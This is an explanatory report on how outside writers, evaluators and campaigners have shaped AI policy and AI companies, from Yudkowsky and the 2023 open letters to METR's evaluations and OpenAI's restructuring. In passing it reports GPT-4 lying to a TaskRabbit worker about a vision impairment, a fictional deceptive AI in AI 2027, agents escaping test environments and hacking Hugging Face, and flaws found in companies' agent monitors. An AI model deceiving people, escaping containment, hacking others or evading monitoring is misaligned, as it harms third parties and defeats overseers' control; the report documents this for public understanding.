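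Some people doubt that Yudkowsky hastened AI much, or that it was bad if he did. Altman has argued that an early start and gradual progress are safer than a late and sudden jump, and he wrote in the same exchange that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for helping to hasten AI. There is also a limit to how much Yudkowsky can have caused, given the history of the technology. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google soon bought their company, and other technology firms began hiring in the field for commercial reasons.

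Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, complains instead that Yudkowsky wanted his own team at MIRI to build the AI and use it for one world-changing act, without asking the rest of humanity. She thinks his readers did not misunderstand him when they set out to build AI safely, because he had meant to do the same. Her interviewer, in Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, thought Yudkowsky would probably have involved more people as he got closer.

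Large companies would almost certainly have built powerful AI without Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Altman and Musk might also have started some AI company anyway, but it is hard to imagine them founding a nonprofit that aimed at AGI and presented itself as the safe alternative to Google without the arguments in Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky, who had no degree and no post, probably helped determine who built frontier AI, though the result was the opposite of what he wanted by then.

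### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says that more than 30,000 experts signed. That overstates their expertise, since members of the public could sign online, but the signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

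No major company announced a pause, and Musk was setting up an AI company of his own. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not credit the letter and complained that it lacked technical detail.

The letter got a better response in Brussels. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act said they shared some of its concerns and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit. World leaders met about AI that November, but the British government called the meeting and had several other reasons to do so.

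Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. The next day, a reporter put his warning to the White House press secretary at a televised briefing. Few independent writers get noticed so quickly at that level, but his warning led to no policy.

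On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of the three leading AI companies.

Akash Wasil helped draft the sentence while working on governance projects at the Center, as he describes in Akash and hath's LessWrong dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He had expected little from it because the pause letter had already come out, and he recalls thinking, "meh, what is an open letter going to do?" The statement was one of about twenty projects on a list. He later judged that his work on that sentence had been more than a hundred times as influential as many other things he did. He finished the drafting before he left for Washington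 that May to meet congressional staff, and after the statement was published, he cited it when he introduced himself.

Politicians also found the sentence convenient to quote. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, included it in full in her annual address in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech on AI that October. In September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, argued that if Altman and Amodei would sign statements comparing the danger of AI to that of nuclear weapons, the United States should have a federal agency for AI, as it had for nuclear weapons. Casar did not name the document, but both men had signed the 2023 statement.

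The statement was easy to sign because it committed nobody to anything. The pause letter would have required Altman, Amodei and Hassabis to stop work, and none of them signed it. A politician who wanted to act on AI could now quote the people building it, which was more persuasive than quoting their critics. But the statement did not tell Sunak or von der Leyen what to do. Sunak had met all three executives on May 24, six days before the statement appeared, and he announced a summit in early June, so the statement can at most have reinforced a decision he was already close to making.

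Wasil's estimate probably gives him too much credit, because it includes the effect of the signatures, which the Center's staff collected. If he had been working elsewhere that spring, his colleagues would probably have written a very similar sentence. Dana could write an equally good sentence but could not get Altman to sign it.

### Ian Hogarth and Dean Ball go into government

A text can also get its author a job. On April 13, 2023, the Financial Times published "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British entrepreneur who had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups. He argued that a few companies were racing towards a technology they could not control, with hardly any oversight, and admitted that he had helped fund the race. On June 18, the British government named him chair of its new £100 million AI taskforce.

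Hogarth was appointed nine weeks after his Financial Times essay appeared, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and his 2018 essay on AI and national rivalry had readers well beyond the industry. Ministers looking for someone who knew the companies, could hire technical staff and took the risks seriously would already have had him on a short list. They may have learned from the Financial Times essay that he was worried enough to want the job.

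Hogarth's boldest proposal in the essay was to move all work on "God-like" AI to one highly secure site, with governments outlawing it everywhere else until researchers could prove it safe. No government has done this. In office he took a more modest step, recruiting researchers who could test the companies' models, and his taskforce grew into the body now called the AI Security Institute. Ministers had announced the taskforce's £100 million in April, before they chose him, so Britain would have had a taskforce anyway. But it was originally meant partly to develop British AI models, and a chair with other concerns might have spent more of the money on that and less on testing.

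Dean Ball took a similar route in the United States. In 2024, while a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank in Virginia, he began a newsletter on AI policy called *Hyperdimensional*. He criticised California's main AI safety bill of that year in detail and suggested alternatives, and other people in AI policy read him closely. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior adviser, where he became the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan. The administration published the plan that July, and it proposed more than ninety federal actions.

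This is the clearest case among these texts of someone going from public writing to supplying official wording, though Ball supplied it as an employee. His newsletter gave officials more than a year of dated evidence of how he thought and how fast he could write. It is unclear which parts of the plan are his, because he drafted it for superiors who had their own views, after the government had collected more than 10,000 public comments. A Republican administration would have published a plan to speed up American AI whoever drafted it. Staff drafters tend to have more say over provisions that their superiors care less about. The plan has several such provisions, including research into how AI models work internally and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Only Ball's former colleagues could say whether he added these or merely kept them in.

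Ball left the White House in August 2025 and later joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures. Explaining the move, he wrote that decisions made inside the companies, out of public view, would prove "more central to the future of AI than most people realize", as Celia Ford reported in Hashim's newsletter. If he is right, outsiders are writing about decisions they mostly can't see. Ford expected that some topics would become off limits for the experts whom companies hire, and that these experts would drift towards their new colleagues' views. She also noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as the median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics.

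### Leopold Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*

Forecasts have reached politicians more easily than proposals, perhaps because a reader can find a forecast alarming without agreeing to anything. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the coming decade of AI. OpenAI had dismissed him from a safety team two months earlier. The company said he had leaked information, but he said the document he shared was harmless and that he was really dismissed for warning the board about weak security.

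Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were adding roughly as much again, for a combined tenfold gain each year. Four years of such growth had taken AI from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, and he thought another four would make AGI plausible by 2027. Millions of copies of that AI could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that because the companies guarded their models poorly, China would steal them unless the US government took over. He expected the government to do so by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project.

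Ivanka Trump, whose father was then running for president, recommended the essay to her followers that September. In November a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It is unclear whether the essay influenced this proposal. Commentators have linked the two, which are closely similar, but the Manhattan Project is the first comparison most Americans would think of, and some of the commissioners had called for a race with China before the essay was written. The essay's effect on investors is easier to establish. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund named after it, which soon managed more than a billion dollars. Like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, he had described AI as dangerous and very powerful, and many of his readers invested in AI.

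A small team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI over safety, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company month by month as it automates its programming in early 2027 and then its research. A Chinese rival steals one of the company's models, and by the end of the year the company has an AI far beyond human ability that only pretends to share its makers' aims. Readers can choose between two endings, and in one the AI kills everyone.

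In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a rare on-record statement from a reader this senior. Douthat asked whether the United States might need to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not rule it out, but he worried that China would carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. A race with China drives the plot of *AI 2027*, so it may have given Vance a reason not to slow down, or confirmed one he already had. The administration's plan two months later was mostly about winning that race.

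Critics challenged the forecast behind the story. Its authors had measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in one version of their model each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, the one after that about four, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. A pseudonymous critic called titotal pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, so the data hardly affected the predicted date. The authors accepted some of the criticism and replaced the model that December with one that gave later dates.

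They also published predictions that could be proven wrong, which few outsiders do. Early in 2026 they compared their predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had forecast, while most of their descriptions of what AI would be like had held up. That is a respectable result for a forecast many people had dismissed as science fiction.

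In autumn 2026 Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, alongside the heads of METR and of Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, reprinted an observer's account of it. By that account the senators themselves explained why it could be dangerous to let AI systems build their successors, and one asked whether to make the practice illegal. That practice is the central mechanism of *AI 2027*. The senators could have learned of the danger there, from their staff or from the news, since AI agents had broken into another company's systems that July. Kokotajlo had been writing about AI systems building their successors long before the incident, which helps explain why he was a witness.

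### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Greg Casar

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI models rather than design them, and so can't determine what the models will want. They compare the outcome to an ice cube in water, which will melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. The two had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and the publisher's description of the book opens with it. They now think the statement understated the problem and want an immediate worldwide halt, according to bb.lv.

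They were deliberately blunt. People who worry about AI disagree over whether to moderate their message, and a review in Astral Codex Ten observed that each side also believes its own approach is better public relations. The moderates want to stay on good terms with academia, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a plain argument.

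The book became a bestseller, and members of the US Congress and the House of Lords cited it, according to Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares also collected endorsements from former security officials. Their *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* includes one from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI centre. He wrote that he doubted AI would cause extinction but that their proposals for global safeguards deserved serious consideration.

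Reviewers were less sure of the argument. Lawfare called the central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether a hostile AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. The authors leave these questions open, and it may be impossible to settle them.

One congressman, Brad Sherman of California, held the book up at a hearing and recommended it. He had been warning colleagues about "engineered intelligence" for many years, so he was using the book to support an opinion he already held.

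Casar would be a better example of influence. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and on September 3, 2026, he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Mowshowitz writes that the book directly convinced Casar of the danger. But Mowshowitz agrees with much of what Yudkowsky says and presented the case as proof that his "methods work", so Casar would need to confirm this second-hand report before anyone could call the book's influence documented.

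Casar's public explanations fit the claim, but could also be explained without it. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he describes superintelligence as a superweapon that could defy an order to shut down, and compares the competition with China to a race in which whoever crosses the finish line falls off a cliff. That is close to the book's title, since in both the outcome is the same whoever wins. But Casar also cites a poll in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban, which could persuade a politician who hadn't read the book.

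He had other reasons to take up AI. In an earlier statement from February 2026, the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, he attacked the Defense Department for pressing Anthropic to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. His objection did not depend on a theory of superintelligence. In August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, he led a letter demanding hearings with the companies' chief executives. The letter, as quoted by Rep. Greg Casar's office, asked what had caused the incidents and what rules would prevent a repeat.

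Hearings and rules are ordinary requests, but within weeks Casar was proposing to ban superintelligence permanently and seek international agreements against it (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The hacking incidents explain why he acted in September better than they explain why he chose a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares had been demanding something similar, as had the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Bengio and many public figures signed it.

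Yudkowsky may also have influenced the bill through its other sponsor, Sanders. In March 2026 Sanders posted a video of himself asking "leading AI experts" in Silicon Valley whether AI endangered humanity, and Yudkowsky appears in it. Gyges (2026), who thinks Yudkowsky and his circle shouldn't make policy, reproduces the post. It is public evidence that the two men were in contact six months before Sanders announced a ban. Sanders and Casar would probably have produced an AI bill in 2026 anyway, but without Yudkowsky and his allies it might well have proposed only a temporary pause and a new regulator.

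Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation had alarmed Congress, he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members came through the room. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying they wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do. The book had been on sale for a year, but it seemed to Soares that they were asking for the first time.

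## How have outsiders changed what AI companies do?

Companies find it harder to dispute a measurement of a product they already sell than an argument about superintelligence. In 2018, one such measurement led three companies to change their software within seven months.

### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled faces in photographs as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies being tested.

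Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with people whose skin ranged from very dark to very light. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three as lighter and the others as darker.

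Microsoft's software was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The other two companies' software misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Photographs from the African parliaments tended to be of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so Gender Shades also reported results for South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and legislators' skin tone varied most. There, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

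Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru sent their paper, "Gender Shades," to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017 with the companies' names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after receiving the paper. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. In August 2018, Buolamwini and another researcher, Deborah Raji, ran the test again, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in 2019.

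| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, spring 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Image software was improving quickly in those years, so some of this would have happened anyway. But it improved most for the group the audit singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when announcing their new versions. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had run this test on them in 2017 and they may have improved too, from an even worse start.

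The companies could also choose how to calculate their error rates. After its update, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The audit later became evidence in a different debate, about whether companies should sell face recognition to the police at all. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police departments until there was a federal law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely. The protests explain the timing, though campaigners might have had a harder case to make without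 two years of published error rates. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's sex, which it had fixed after the audit.

Buolamwini and Gebru didn't need permission, because they used the same paid service as any software developer and got their photographs from government websites. Dana could run a similar test on a chatbot sold to the public, but she couldn't test for the near misses that worry her, because they happen on companies' own computers, often with models outsiders can't use.

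### METR and the first safety frameworks

METR, the nonprofit that estimated how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, began in 2022 as a small project within the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the center, and Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led the project. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the group test early versions to see whether the model could act on its own in dangerous ways, such as copying itself to a new server and raising money to keep running. The testers connected the model to a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. The model failed at most of the important tasks, though the testers could not test the final version. In the best-known episode, the model tried to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and wrote to him that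 it had a vision impairment.

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early models since GPT-4, and by GPT-5 it had several outside groups testing for deception, hacking and other risks. But a test before release doesn't commit a company to anything. When GPT-4 was tested, OpenAI had no published rule about what to do if the model copied itself successfully.

Barnes's group proposed such a rule, an early form of safety framework that it called a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a company matches its safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. It also says in advance how it will test for those capabilities and what it will do if a model develops one before the safeguards are ready, which may include pausing. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023, and credited the group with the idea. The group, which took the name METR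 that December, published its own explanation a week after Anthropic's policy, according to *Updates*, its dated list of publications.

This is good evidence that an outside group supplied the wording, since Anthropic had no obvious reason to share the credit. Other researchers were working on similar ideas in 2023, and some kind of safety framework would probably have appeared within a year or two without METR. METR seems to have sped this up and shaped the result.

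The frameworks spread quickly. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write their own. By February 2025, METR counted eight companies with policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

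Critics thought from the start that the policies promised too little. Siméon Campos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, complained in October 2023 that the policies didn't specify how much risk was acceptable, which a safety plan in an older industry would specify. Companies could also rewrite their own policies. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define the safeguards for each level of danger before building a model at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having done this in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had published its revisions.

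Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, because it thought pausing alone would achieve little while they carried on. No rule therefore required the delay it announced in November 2026, which was its chief executive's choice. The duty to test models and publish the results is the part of METR's idea that has lasted best. The promise to pause, which would have demanded the most from a company, lasted less than two and a half years at Anthropic, the first company to make it.

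METR has since become a regular critic of what companies publish. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report on AI that automates research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic let METR review its next report too. METR's staff have also attacked the systems companies use to monitor their AI agents, spending three weeks on Anthropic's in March and, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, three weeks on OpenAI's that autumn. They found new vulnerabilities in both. Companies have a clear reason to fix such flaws once they know about them, so these findings may have changed more than METR's published essays have.

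METR gives up some control over what it publishes in exchange for access. METR (2026) disclosed in June that its post about GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication. Wehner lists this kind of collaboration as one way to influence a company, but warns that outsiders may have to be less candid to keep a good relationship, or may end up making the company look more respectable.

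### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. A week later, METR published what outside investigators of such an incident should ask, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then investigated the hack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

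OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, which grew to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even so, the three produced a public account of events that nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise have examined.

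The following month both companies promised outsiders much more access. In an essay calling for slower progress, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on September 12. The White House accord at the end of the month included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic's first choice for the evaluation was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. METR is less exposed to this problem because it announced $71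 million in new funding commitments in August.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, is much stronger. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing what was removed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports these terms and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

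METR probably influenced that change. In a proposal published the day before the announcement, it had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. But METR and Anthropic were negotiating throughout, so the proposal may partly describe what Anthropic had already conceded. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, got more limited terms. It is in the lowest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up, where evaluators do narrower work and need approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more once its first review was finished.

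The promise went less well at OpenAI, which in October dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators, which matters because staff are often the ones who know where evaluators should look.

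On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will spend about six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will monitor training mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will study a single large training run, and Mother Jones notes that OpenAI admitted this is narrower than METR had proposed.

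The assessors still have less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI decides in advance which employees they may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz, who describes the terms in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the four studies but observed that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

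OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House accord. The accord commits OpenAI to much less than Altman had promised in September.

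A company could give evaluators all the access they ask for and still receive a reassuring report about a dangerous model. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to learn from a test how a model will behave outside it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results are less accurate for groups of agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, than for single models.

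Two former OpenAI employees made much of this possible by starting METR, a small group that companies came to trust. METR took about four years to go from testing an early GPT-4 to having desks at Anthropic. The attack on Hugging Face probably prompted the companies' pledges in September, but METR had already worked out what an evaluator should ask for.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI had been in trouble before for restricting what its people could say. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, resigned in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising it and from revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and wrote on LessWrong that the shares had been worth at least 85% of his family's net worth.

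Secrecy had protected the agreement, since people who signed it could not talk about it and anyone who wanted to talk had a great deal to lose. Kokotajlo could talk because he had not signed. On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in Vox. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work had resigned a few days earlier, and reporters had begun to wonder why former employees said so little.

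Altman replied the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was already correcting its paperwork. Piper then published company documents, including some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. On May 23, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Altman may well have signed documents without reading every clause, but the company enforced the agreement until it became public.

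OpenAI gave way quickly because the change cost it little money and the people it had threatened included friends and former colleagues of the staff it most needed to keep. In Brookings' *Researchers United*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that such employees have unusual power because only a small number of people can extend what the best models do. The essay, from early 2025, is partly an appeal to those employees to organise, and it may exaggerate what they can achieve. But its argument fits this case, in which the company's own workers were the injured party.

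Without Kokotajlo, another employee would probably have refused to sign eventually, and Piper or somebody else would have found out. Until then, more people would have left under the old terms. OpenAI's release of former employees from those terms was also hard to take back, because they had it in writing.

Kokotajlo won a narrower change than he wanted. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies asked for a right to warn the public about risks, which would have limited the companies' power to punish people for sharing confidential information. The companies did not adopt it. OpenAI said it dismissed the three employees in October 2026 for breaking its confidentiality rules, so giving up the ban on criticism would not have protected them.

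Nobody had offered Dana an agreement, so she could not have refused to sign one. She might have done something like Piper's part, which was to notice what a former employee had written in a public forum, get the documents and check them. But Piper had a well-known publication behind her and sources who trusted her, and both take years to acquire.

### The fight over OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors' profits were capped. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated social purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would have received shares in the company and lost control of it.

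OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than a capped-profit structure could attract. Investors were also pressing for the change, and SoftBank had made an investment conditional on it, as Wehner notes.

Charity law gave outsiders a way to oppose OpenAI's conversion. A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and the attorney general of its state can go to court if they don't. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had this power. Most members of the public can't bring such a case, but they can ask an attorney general to do so. Dozens of California charities and labour groups asked Bonta to protect the nonprofit's assets. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton published a letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking both officials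 to stop the conversion. The letter quoted OpenAI's founding documents and explained which safeguards the conversion would remove. Elon Musk was meanwhile suing OpenAI over the same plan.

On May 5, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. By that account the campaigners had some influence, but both officials had begun asking questions months before the letter and, unlike the campaigners, could have blocked the plan. Jennings and Bonta would probably have demanded concessions even without the letter. They might have settled for a fair price for the nonprofit's share of the company, but the letter may have led them to care more about who controlled it.

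In the settlement that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It can also appoint and dismiss the corporation's directors, and a safety committee under it can order the company to halt a model's release. OpenAI said the deal made the nonprofit stronger and gave it far more to give away. Many campaigners thought they had won nonprofit control mostly in name. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, and the cap on investors' profits was gone.

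The terms have been severely tested once, when models in an internal test attacked Hugging Face before there was any release to halt. On November 16, 2026, Bonta, who had approved OpenAI's new structure a year earlier, sued the company over the attack in a San Francisco court. He alleged that it had built dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it was being singled out for a problem every major AI company had found. Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, in remarks quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

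### The Midas Project

The Midas Project, a watchdog that Tyler Johnston runs with very few staff, took part in the fight over the nonprofit. In June 2025 it helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and former employees' complaints about how the company was run. OpenAI later subpoenaed it in the Musk case, demanding information about its funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was backing his apparent allies. Johnston said Musk had never funded him. By October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* had reported that OpenAI subpoenaed more nonprofits than anyone had realised. A large company can easily handle such a demand, but answering one could use up months of work and money for a group of Johnston's size or for Dana.

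Much of Midas's work involves comparing companies' conduct with their promises, which needs no special access. Midas kept a public record of which companies had met the deadline they accepted in Seoul for publishing a safety framework. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final version, and xAI published one that August. xAI had already promised to do so, so at most Midas made the delay embarrassing.

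SB 53 gave such comparisons legal weight, because a company that departs from its published framework may now be breaking the law. In February 2026 Midas accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Midas read the framework as requiring extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it thought GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

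The accusation drew national coverage and forced OpenAI to explain how it interpreted its own rules, but OpenAI kept selling the model. Bonta's lawsuit nine months later concerned the July attack and relied on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so it is little evidence that Midas had persuaded him. Midas may also have had effects that aren't visible. For instance, OpenAI's lawyers may now read each framework more carefully before a release.

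Dana could make the same kind of complaint, since the frameworks are public and she is good at reading them closely. But she would be in a weaker position than Schrems was in Ireland, because only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the law doesn't require him to investigate her complaint or tell her why he hasn't.

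## What does direct contact with lawmakers achieve?

Many lawmakers answer strangers. In 2023 one man got more than fifty meetings with congressional staff, mostly by sending emails. Starting in 2024, a small British campaign persuaded 125 parliamentarians to sign a warning about AI. Neither effort has produced a law so far.

### Akash Wasil in Washington

Wasil, who had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement, had done almost no policy work when he went to Washington that May. After asking ten to twenty people in AI governance for advice, he relied mainly on cold outreach, approaching decision-makers without an introduction or earlier contact. He sent a short email to congressional staff who handled technology. In it, he said he was at the Center for AI Safety, described it in a line or two, and said he was preparing a response to a federal agency's request for comments on AI.

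Akash and hath report that the email led to most of Wasil's 50 to 70 meetings in May and June. Wasil doubted he could have got so many on any other subject. ChatGPT was six months old, and staff with many other priorities were glad to meet someone who could explain what a large language model was. Few of them treated extinction as science fiction, though he had expected them to. Many agreed that the danger was real and said they were pleased somebody was working on it, but had no plans to work on it themselves.

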